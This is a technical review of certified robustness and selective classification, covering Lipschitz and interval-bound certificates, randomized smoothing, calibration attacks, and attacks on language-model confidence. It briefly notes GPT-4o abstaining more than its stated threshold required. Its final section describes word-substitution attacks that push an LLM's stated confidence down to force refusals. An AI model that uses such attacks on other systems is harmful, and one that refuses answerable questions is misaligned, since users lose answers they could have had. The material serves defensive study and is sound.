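A network is a chain of layers, and its maximum rate of change is at most the product of the maximum rates of its layers. If one layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to 3 and the next by up to 2, the two together can stretch them by at most 6. The true maximum may be much lower, because the two layers may stretch different directions the most.

For ordinary networks, this product is too large to be useful. On CIFAR-10 it exceeded ten million, so at the budget that Leino and colleagues used, the top logit would have to lead by more than a million. Their training reduces the bound to 15.8. They include the abstain output during training but never mark it as the correct label, so the loss is low only if the network labels an image correctly and by a sufficient margin. Measurements show that the true constant is at least 11.0, so the bound is fairly tight. Without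 such training, a similar margin test made one of Zhang and colleagues' detectors reject most clean images.

The global bound holds for all inputs, so it needs computing only once, and the check then adds almost no computation to each answer. A local bound, computed for each input from its own neighbourhood, can be smaller and should in principle accept more inputs. However, Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of inputs that a network can certify with local bounds, another network can certify the same inputs, with the same labels, using one global bound. In that network, the output grows evenly with the distance from the boundary, so the local and global rates of change are equal. The theorem does not show that training will find such a network.

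The proof also depends on the program computing the bound correctly. Leino and colleagues estimate the most each layer can stretch its input with the power method, which repeatedly applies the layer to a vector and approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too low and the classifier may certify inputs that are not robust. They accept rough estimates during training but require the method to converge before the network is used.

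*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) argues that this way of computing the bounds is not guaranteed to be sound. The paper reimplements the approach in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check that a program meets its specification. The Dafny program computes sound bounds after training and stores one for each pair of classes. It can then check any output against any perturbation budget.

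#### Verified accuracy

Verified accuracy in the next table is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The selective classifier answers this same share correctly when there is no attack. Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD are measured on the underlying network without abstention. Accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on the verified accuracy that any proof could achieve. All budgets are ℓ2 distances.

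| Images | Budget ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy | Best earlier verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

The last column covers earlier methods with deterministic guarantees. Randomized smoothing, whose guarantees are statistical, reached 64.2% on CIFAR-10 but took over ten hours to certify the test set, compared with 0.4 seconds for the GloRo Net.

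On CIFAR-10, the classifier answers 58.4% of clean images correctly. It abstains on another 18.6% that the underlying network would have labelled correctly, and on an unknown number that the network would have mislabelled. In exchange, an attacker with a budget of 36/255 cannot cause an accepted error on any of the 77.0% of images that the network labels correctly when clean. With twice that budget, the guarantee still holds for the 58.4% that the classifier answers correctly.

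These changes are very small. A budget of 36/255 allows one pixel value to change by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about two-thirds of a step each.

The loose bounds cause some of the abstentions. On MNIST at 1.58, 19% of digits withstood PGD but failed the proof. A stronger attack would probably have changed some of their labels, and the classifier rejected the rest unnecessarily.

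The operator also can't tell from an abstention whether someone has altered the image, since a clean image near the boundary and an attacked image produce the same output. This fits what Cullen, Montague and colleagues, in *Position*, call "the paradox of detection without distinction", which they list among the gaps between certified robustness and practical security. They also warn that users may expect too much of a "guaranteed" classifier, which can itself create a security risk.

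### Interval bounds

A network can also learn when to abstain, through an extra class like the one in CARL. In *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter train such a network so they can prove that no allowed change to a given image makes the network give a wrong label instead of abstaining.

For an image x with true label y, and with a for the abstain class, the condition is that for every wrong class k

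$$\min_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\ \max\big(z_y-z_k,\ z_a-z_k\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

The certificate guarantees that, at every point in the ball, the right class or the abstain class scores at least as high as any wrong class. The classifier therefore always outputs the right label or abstains. It may switch between the two within the ball, so the certificate does not limit forced rejections.

To check the condition, Sheikholeslami and colleagues use interval bound propagation, a method from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). It starts with the range that each pixel can take and works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths ρ, a layer with weights W and offsets b has outputs with

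$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad \rho'=|W|\,\rho$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The activation function then applies to both ends of each range.

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how this works. The input is the brightness x of a stop sign, the clean value is 0.5, and the neurons are $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,1-x)$. The outputs lead the score of the wrong class, "yield", by these amounts:

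- "stop": $3h_1-h_2-0.8$
- "abstain": $3h_2-h_1-0.9$

On the clean sign both neurons are 0.5, so "stop" leads "yield" by 0.2 and "abstain" leads it by 0.1, and the network answers "stop". For three budgets, interval bounds give these ranges:

| ε | Each neuron | Lead of "stop" | Lead of "abstain" | Average of the two leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.04 to 0.36 | −0.06 to 0.26 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
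| 0.07 | 0.43 to 0.57 | −0.08 to 0.48 | −0.18 to 0.38 | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 | −0.20 to 0.60 | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.05 to 0.35 |

At ε = 0.04, the lead of "stop" over "yield" is always positive, so the classifier can never output "yield". At 0.07, neither the lead of "stop" over "yield" nor the lead of "abstain" over "yield" is always positive, but their average is. If the average of two numbers is positive, at least one of them must be, so at every point either "stop" or "abstain" scores higher than "yield". This certificate would not be possible for a network without the abstain class.

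At 0.10, the proof fails even though "yield" still cannot win. The two neurons always add up to 1, which makes the true average lead 0.15 at every brightness. Interval bounds don't account for this, so they include the impossible case where both neurons are 0.40. Each further layer adds more impossible combinations, which makes the bounds looser.

Training uses the same interval bounds. Adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss because its attack step may not find the worst perturbation. Interval bounds overestimate that loss, so a network that achieves a low loss on them is certain to be robust. However, the network has to learn to keep its bounds tight as well as classify images.

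### Several abstain classes

Baharlouei and colleagues gave the network several abstain classes, because a single one may not cover all the attacked inputs. In their simplest example, inputs are numbers, with real data clustered around 0 and attacked inputs around −10 and 10. A linear network with one abstain class can reject inputs on only one side, so it accepts half of the attacked inputs and is wrong on 34% of all inputs. With two abstain classes, it can reject everything below −5 and above 5, and the error falls to about 0.5%.

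An extra layer could merge the abstain classes into one and give the same outputs, but the interval bounds would be looser. In a small test with 400 points, the network with two abstain classes left 13 unverified, and an equivalent network with an extra layer and one abstain class left 21.

To verify an image, the program takes a weighted average of the leads of the right class and all the abstain classes, and looks for weights that keep this average positive throughout the ball. Equal weights were enough in the two-neuron example. In general, the program starts with all the weight on the right class and adjusts the weights step by step.

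Adding abstain classes can also make a network worse. Training may give two of them nearly the same weights, so that they catch the same attacks. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy. In the one-dimensional example, if both abstain classes start on the right-hand side, both stay there after training and the attacks on the left get through. On CIFAR-10, verified accuracy in a shallow network improved up to four abstain classes and then declined, and with ten it was lower than with one.

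To fix this, they penalize any abstain class whose average weight in the proofs, over a batch of images, falls below a threshold. With the penalty, a network with ten abstain classes did almost as well as the best network without it, so an operator doesn't have to search for the right number of them. They suggest using as many abstain classes as ordinary ones.

#### Verified and clean accuracy

These results are for deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and were converted from error rates. Budgets are ℓ∞ distances. β-CROWN is a slower verifier that splits the possible inputs into cases wherever the bounds don't determine whether a neuron is active.

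| Network and verifier | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Verified, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Verified, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstain class, interval bounds | 49.5% | 31.6% | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| One abstain class, interval bounds | 44.4% | 36.4% | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| Several abstain classes, interval bounds | 43.3% | 38.6% | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| Several abstain classes, β-CROWN | 43.3% | 42.5% | 33.8% | 37.2% |

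Adding one abstain class raised verified accuracy by about five percentage points at the smaller budget and ten at the larger one, and adding several raised it further. The last row can't be compared fairly with the first two, because the other networks might also have gained from the better verifier.

At 16/255, the verified share is higher than the clean accuracy. It can be higher because the condition accepts an abstention anywhere in the ball, including on the clean image. At least 3.4% of the images must be verified even though the network abstains on their clean versions. A network that rejected everything would be 100% verified. Robust accuracy with detection can never exceed clean accuracy, so these figures don't measure it. The verified accuracy of the network with one abstain class, which Tramèr found to match that of a certified classifier at half the distance, is also slightly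 too high if that network abstained on clean images.

The clean figures also need care because they count both abstentions and wrong labels as errors. The network with several abstain classes labels 43.3% of clean images correctly at 8/255, but that figure doesn't show how often the network is wrong when it doesn't abstain, which an operator would most want to know.

Two figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. β-CROWN gave an upper limit of 57.6% on one network's failure rate, but a network with several abstain classes and almost the same clean error failed on 60.3% of images under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. An attack cannot succeed more often than a valid proof allows, so either the two networks differ more than their clean errors suggest or one of the figures is wrong.

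Methods that prove robustness give up considerable accuracy at this budget. CPR's robust accuracy with detection was about 57% at 8/255 under all the attacks that Chen and colleagues tried, compared with the verified 42.5%, even though CPR was judged on a stricter measure. But a better attack could lower CPR's figure, whereas no attack within the budget can lower a valid verified one.

A GloRo Net runs its check on every input and abstains if the check fails, so each answer comes with its own guarantee. The condition for a trained abstain class, however, depends on the true label, which is known only for test images. An operator can therefore use it to estimate what share of similar images is safe, but not to check whether a particular answer is safe.

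## Randomized smoothing and what its abstentions guarantee

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, whereas Lipschitz and interval bounds depend on the details of every layer. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the labels of only a limited share of them. For text, the method changes words at random instead of adding noise.

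Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee that the vote shares alone allow when the noise is Gaussian. If f is the network, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. At σ = 0.5 the noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against, and an ordinary network misreads many of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their network on noisy images. Newer versions put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary network to remove the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) also trained the network on the denoiser's most harmful mistakes. Their paper, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing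 Against Covariate Shift*, reported the best certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Prediction by vote

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares for a deep network, so the classifier has to estimate them. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run the network on n noisy copies and count the labels.
2. Take the two labels with the most votes.
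3. Compute the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of those votes were a fair coin toss.
4. If the probability is at most α, return the label with more votes. Otherwise abstain.

The significance level α is usually 0.001. For a stop sign that the network sometimes takes for a yield sign, the test gives these outputs:

| Votes for "stop" and "yield" | Probability with fair coin tosses | Output at α = 0.001 |
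|---|---|---|
| 58 to 42 | 0.13 | ⊥ |
| 66 to 34 | 0.0018 | ⊥ |
| 67 to 33 | 0.0009 | stop |
| 70 to 30 | 0.00008 | stop |
| 580 to 420 | below 0.000001 | stop |

The test compares only the two labels with the most votes, so the classifier can answer without a majority. For example, it answers "stop" if "stop" gets 40 votes, "yield" gets 10 and the rest are spread across many other signs.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the procedure returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α. This guarantees agreement with g, but g may be wrong about x. If the network classifies most noisy copies of a stop sign as a yield sign, sampling more copies makes the procedure more likely to return "yield".

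### What an abstention means

The smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close to establish a winner, whereas a detector abstains when an input looks manipulated. The ideal classifier g never abstains. The procedure abstains only because it estimates g from a limited number of copies. With ten times as many copies and the same shares, the vote of 58 to 42 becomes 580 to 420, and the classifier answers.

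A method that computes the vote shares exactly does not need this kind of abstention, because there is no sampling error to test for. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) describes one that does this with 32 runs of the network on a CIFAR-10 image.

An operator should therefore not treat these abstentions as signs of an attack. Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of clean ImageNet photographs, with σ = 0.25 and 100 noisy copies of each. An attack that gives a wrong label a large majority among the noisy copies would cause no abstention.

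### The certified radius

Suppose a label has a vote share of at least $p_A$ at x, and every other label has a share of at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the first label for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If all the other votes might belong to a single rival, then $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.5 and a share of 0.9, it is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

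The proof is based on the network that would lose the most votes when the input moves by r. That network has a straight boundary at right angles to the move, and its share of the votes falls from p to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$. In the example, the share falls from 0.9 to 0.78 after a move of 0.25, to 0.61 after 0.5, and to one half after 0.64. Any other network with the same starting share loses no more. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) says this black-box property is why smoothing can be applied to any classifier without modification.

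To certify an input, Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 fresh copies to estimate its share. They compute a lower bound on that share with 99.9% confidence and put the bound into the formula. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

Certification requires the top label to win a majority of the votes, while prediction requires only a clear lead over the runner-up. If the top label gets 45% of the votes and the next gets 20%, the classifier returns the top label but can't certify it. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) notes that prediction tends to abstain less often than certification.

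The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the lower bound on the share is only $\alpha^{1/n}$. At σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000.

Some implementations discard uncertain votes, which can make the calculated radius too large because an attacker may also change which votes the code discards. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examines published code that filters the network's predictions by confidence before counting them. Suppose 60 of 100 copies give a confident "stop", 10 give a confident "yield", and the code discards the other 30. The shares of all copies, 0.60 and 0.10, give a valid radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5 (before allowing for sampling error). If only the remaining votes are counted, "stop" has 86% of them and the calculated radius rises to 0.53.

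### Forced rejections inside the radius

Within the certified radius, g keeps its label, so the prediction procedure returns that label or abstains, except with probability α. An attacker who stays within the radius can therefore force an abstention but not a wrong answer, up to the stated error probabilities. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can bring the vote close to a tie just inside the radius, which makes the classifier abstain often.

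When the winning label has a share of 0.9 and σ = 0.5, forced rejections can start well before the edge of the radius. With 100 copies, the winning label needs 67 votes, and in the worst case a change of about 0.43 is enough to make the classifier abstain half the time. With 10,000 copies, the change must be about 0.62. Using more copies therefore helps protect against forced rejections and also reduces ordinary abstentions. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winning label keeps a set margin over the runner-up.

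The error probability matters more if the attacker can try repeatedly. When two labels are almost tied, the label with the smaller share gets at least 67 of 100 votes about 0.044% of the time. Someone who submitted such an image 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, would have about a 35% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Returning a stored answer for repeated images would not help much, since the attacker can change one pixel imperceptibly between attempts.

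*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) considers an adversary who interferes with training so that they can trigger abstentions later.

### Inputs that the classifier rejects when clean

The usual certificate does not cover a clean input on which the procedure abstains, because there is no label to certify. Yet these are the inputs for which an attacker can turn an abstention into an accepted error. The proof of Cohen and colleagues contains an inequality that limits this move, although they use it only to bound the runner-up's share for inputs that get a certificate. If a wrong label has a share of p on the clean input, a change of size r can raise that share to at most

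$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma\big)$$

With 100 copies, the classifier usually rejects a clean stop sign that gets 55% of the votes for "stop" and 45% for "yield". If σ = 0.5, a change of 0.5 can add 1 to Φ⁻¹(0.45) = −0.13, which raises the share of "yield" to Φ(0.87) = 0.81. A vote of 81 to 19 easily passes the test, so the smoothed classifier returns a wrong answer on a sign that it had rejected before the change.

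A stricter acceptance rule gives rejected inputs some protection. If the classifier answers only when the top label has a share of at least τ, an attacker needs a change of at least $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)-\Phi^{-1}(p))$ to get the wrong label accepted. At σ = 0.5, this gives the following distances:

| Wrong label's share on the clean input | Required share 0.67 | Required share 0.90 | Required share 0.99 |
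|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.43 |
| 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 1.04 |

In the example, when the required share is 0.9, no change smaller than 0.70 can get "yield" accepted. The last row covers inputs that the classifier already misclassifies and rejects.

These distances refer to true vote shares. When the share is estimated from a sample, the classifier should answer only if the lower confidence bound on the share reaches τ. For τ = 0.9 and α = 0.001, that takes 99 votes out of 100, or just under 9,100 out of 10,000. The rule also has to count all votes, unlike the standard test, which compares only the top two labels.

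An operator normally sees only the image that arrives, which may already be altered. The same inequality also bounds a label's share on the original image. If a label has a share of 0.9 on the image received and the attacker could have changed the image by at most 0.5, the label had a share of at least 0.61 on the original. So the attacker can cause an accepted error only on clean images where the wrong label already has a share of at least 0.61.

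This protection also lets an attacker force more rejections. Suppose the right label has a share of 0.95 on a clean image. If the classifier answers whenever a label has a majority, an attacker needs a change of at least 0.82 to get a wrong label accepted. Requiring a share of 0.9 raises this to 1.46, but a change of 0.18 may then be enough to make the classifier abstain. The classifier also abstains on clean inputs whose top share is between 0.5 and 0.9.

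### Averaging confidence instead of counting votes

A vote discards the network's confidence, so a copy that the network labels with 51% confidence counts as much as one that it labels with 99%. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) instead averages the softmax scores over the noisy copies and certifies a distance within which the average for the predicted label stays above a chosen threshold. A selective classifier that abstains when this average falls below the threshold will keep answering within that distance.

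Their simplest bounds are the vote-share formulas with the average score in place of p. In the stop sign example, an average "yield" score of 0.45 could rise to 0.81 after a change of 0.5. This bound assumes the worst case, in which the network gives "yield" a score of 1 on some copies and 0 on the others.

Kumar and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by also using the distribution of the scores. Three networks with the same average show how much this can matter:

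| "Yield" scores on the noisy copies of the clean sign | Average | Highest possible average after a change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on 45% of copies, 0 on the rest | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 on half of the copies, 0 on the rest | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 0.45 on every copy | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The last limit is so low because Gaussian noise reaches every possible image. If the network gave noticeably higher scores in some region the attacker could exploit, some of the copies would land there and receive those scores. A finite sample raises the limit slightly, to 0.49 with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence. A threshold of 0.80 would still reject the attacked sign, although the vote-share bound alone could not rule out an accepted error.

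Kumar and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on confidence, but their experiments test only the lower bounds, which limit how far an attack can reduce confidence in a predicted label. They do not test upper bounds on confidence in wrong labels, which would protect rejected inputs.

Their measurements also show that a certified radius is a poor substitute for confidence, because a network can give the same label to almost every noisy copy of an image with low confidence each time. At σ = 0.25, radius and confidence were hardly correlated. On CIFAR-10 some images had high confidence scores and small radii, while on ImageNet many had low scores and large radii.

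### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A guaranteed confidence of 0.9 helps an operator only if answers with that confidence are right about 90% of the time. Kumar and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee this property, which is called calibration.

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) first showed how much an attacker can damage calibration on ordinary networks. They extended Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, which changes confidences but not predicted labels. On ImageNet, with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 3.7 to 47.2 percentage points. For an adversarially trained network, the most harmful version of the attack raised the gap from 9.0 to 13.5 points.

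They then bounded the damage for smoothed classifiers. They started with inputs whose labels provably cannot change within a radius R and whose confidences provably stay between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between an answer's confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It is worst when every right answer has confidence l and every wrong answer has confidence u. For example, if the confidence of a right answer can fall to 0.7 and that of a wrong answer can rise to 0.8, the worst score for the pair is (0.3² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.365.

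The calibration error is harder to bound because it averages over groups of answers with similar confidence, and an attack can move answers between groups. Emde and colleagues search for the worst combination numerically. The search may miss it, so the figures below are estimates of the worst case and not strict limits. They are for CIFAR-10, and the last column shows the lower error of two training methods that add attacks on calibration:

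| Radius | Certified accuracy | Calibration error, ordinary adversarial training | Calibration error, best calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3 | 41.3 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4 | 47.1 |

At a radius of 0.5, confidence could be wrong by almost 50 percentage points on average, even though no label changed. A confidence threshold set on clean data would not be reliable after such an attack. The special training helps at the larger radii, but the errors remain large.

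Emde and colleagues certify calibration at a given radius only for inputs whose labels they can certify at that radius. This excludes inputs with close votes, so the results do not show how often an attacker could turn abstentions into accepted errors.

### Certified accuracy and the cost of sampling

Certified accuracy at a radius r counts only images that get the right label and a certified radius of at least r, so every abstention is a failure. These are the results of Emde and colleagues' adversarially trained networks and of the original networks, with the best noise level for each radius in the latter case:

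| Radius | CIFAR-10, Emde and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 43% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 35–38% | 22% | 37% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy fell to 19% at a radius of 2 and 12% at a radius of 3. Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable because an ImageNet photograph has many more pixels. A change of 0.5 spread evenly across the image alters each value by about 2.3 brightness steps in a CIFAR-10 image, but only by a third of a step in an ImageNet photograph of the usual size.

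Recent abstention figures are scarcer. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* reports a run of standard Gaussian smoothing on the full CIFAR-10 test set, with 10,000 noisy copies of each image for estimation. The procedure gave a positive radius to 91.2% of the images and so abstained on 8.8%.

Certifying one image with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. They certified 500 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images; certifying all of them would have taken about two months on one graphics card. Prediction can be much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies.

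Later work reduces the computation needed. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes an earlier scheme that checks a fixed radius by trying 100 copies first, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000, and stops as soon as it succeeds. The scheme always abstains when the true share is too close to the required one. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation, and reports nearly tenfold faster certification with higher certified accuracy.

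*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic certificates, argues that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it would require many more copies. But if all the votes agree, reducing the chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% takes only twice as many copies for the same radius, although no number of copies can reduce it to zero.

### How abstentions change the reported results

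Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet predictions at σ = 0.25 show how the treatment of abstentions can reverse a comparison:

| Noisy copies | Right | Wrong | Rejected | Accuracy, abstentions as errors | Accuracy among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 65% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 68% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 69% | 70% |

(One sentence in the paper's appendix gives an abstention rate of 4% for 10,000 copies, which contradicts the appendix's own table.)

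Going from 100 to 10,000 copies produced 11 more answers per hundred images, 4 right and 7 wrong. More copies therefore improve the classifier if abstentions count as errors, but make it worse if it is judged only on the images it answers. The close votes were mostly on images that g misclassified, so the abstentions screened out errors even though the test only checks whether the vote is clear. An operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers might therefore prefer fewer copies, though an attacker could then force abstentions more easily. Requiring a minimum vote share would remove uncertain answers more directly, without the extra sampling error that comes from using fewer copies.

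Certified accuracy also counts abstentions as errors, for example in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022). This affects the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy without an attack fell from 83% to 47% as the noise level σ rose from 0.12 to 1.00. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) attributes part of such losses to abstentions when the top label has less than half of the votes and the procedure assigns all the other votes to one rival. The top label may still be right in some of these cases.

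A difference in certified accuracy between two methods can come mostly from abstentions. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares noise adapted to the attacker's capabilities with equal noise on all features of network traffic. In one comparison, certified accuracy was 72 percentage points higher with adapted noise, mostly because the abstention rate was 60 points lower. On one dataset, the smoothed classifier abstained on 44% to 68% of inputs with equal noise and on 8% to 14% with adapted noise. On another, certified accuracy was low because the classifier labelled only 30% to 42% of inputs correctly. Sampling more noisy copies of each input could settle some of the close votes that caused abstentions on the first dataset, but it would not correct the wrong labels on the second.

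## Attacks on the confidence and abstention of language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can abstain by writing a sentence such as "I don't know". An operator can also let it answer every question and then discard the answers that look unreliable. An attacker can target either method by replacing, misspelling or adding words. Researchers usually require the altered text to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by another model, instead of setting a perturbation budget.

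### How a language model can abstain

When a language model answers "Danube" to the question of which river flows through Vienna, it assigns a probability to each token it writes. The operator can accept the answer if these probabilities are high enough. The usual score is the average of their logarithms, which for two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 corresponds to 0.85 per token. Averaging prevents long answers from scoring badly just because they are long.

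Many commercial models do not expose these probabilities. The operator can instead prompt the model to state its confidence and set a threshold on that. Another method is to sample ten answers and accept the most common one if, say, eight of them agree in meaning, even if their wording differs.

A model can also decide for itself whether to abstain, either because the prompt offers abstention as an option or because fine-tuning has taught it when to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier methods of this kind. One fine-tunes a model using a measure of how much its sampled answers differ in meaning, and another teaches it to write special tokens that express its confidence.

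Thresholds on these scores can fail even without an attacker. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 scores on the models Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They chose thresholds that should catch a given share of wrong answers, and measured how far the share actually caught was from that target. These are the average gaps, in percentage points, for Llama-3-8B on general-knowledge questions:

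| Score | Threshold set on similar questions | Threshold set on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 3.0 | 10.3 |
| Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| Similarity between sampled answers | 4.1 | 16.9 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 28.0 |

Stated confidence did badly even on similar questions, probably because models state only a few different values, which makes it hard to set a precise threshold.

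### Whether confidence drives abstention

If a model decides for itself when to abstain, an attack on its confidence affects its abstentions only if the model uses that confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with factual questions that had four possible answers. Their experiment had four phases:

1. The model had to answer all 1,000 questions. The researchers recorded the probability of its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. In a separate query, they asked how confident it was in its answer.
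2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers altered the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, and counted its abstentions.
4. They told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly. Its confidence in the first phase, when it could not abstain, predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points.

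However, GPT-4o did not use its confidence very well. Its selective risk was 31%, only about five percentage points below its error rate when it had to answer every question. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same shape, a simple threshold on token probability with the same coverage would have had a selective risk of about 6%. The prompt may have contributed to the poor result by warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

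#### The intervention on Gemma

For the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues used 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, it had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and on the other 25, only slightly. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's. They then added this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it from them, while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

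Without the intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Between these extremes, coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% is less informative than it seems, because the measured shift includes the abstain option's probability, and Gemma abstained exactly when that option had the highest probability. The researchers also chose the 50 questions by how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, so the added activations may partly represent a reluctance to abstain instead of confidence in the answer.

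In the fourth phase, both the stated threshold and the confidence recorded in the first phase affected abstention, with about equal weight. GPT-4o was too cautious. When its confidence was 80% and the stated threshold was only 46%, it still abstained half of the time.

The wording of the instruction strongly affected how often Gemma abstained. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and they used the paraphrase with the highest rate. An attacker who can edit the instruction may therefore be able to change how often a model abstains without changing its confidence.

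Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token probability, but it was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), so an attack that changes one may leave the other mostly unchanged. The models were tested only on multiple-choice questions, which they answered without writing out any reasoning.

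### Lowering stated confidence

An attacker who lowers the confidence of a correct answer below the threshold forces a rejection. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to do this by altering text. They needed only the model's written output. Two of their attacks work as follows:

1. Delete each word of the question in turn and record how much the stated confidence falls.
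2. Rank the words by the size of this fall.
3. Starting at the top of the ranking, replace words with synonyms or introduce typing errors, and look for a version with lower confidence and a similar meaning.

Two simpler attacks make random changes and look for those that lower the model's confidence. One adds typos, and the other replaces, swaps or removes words.

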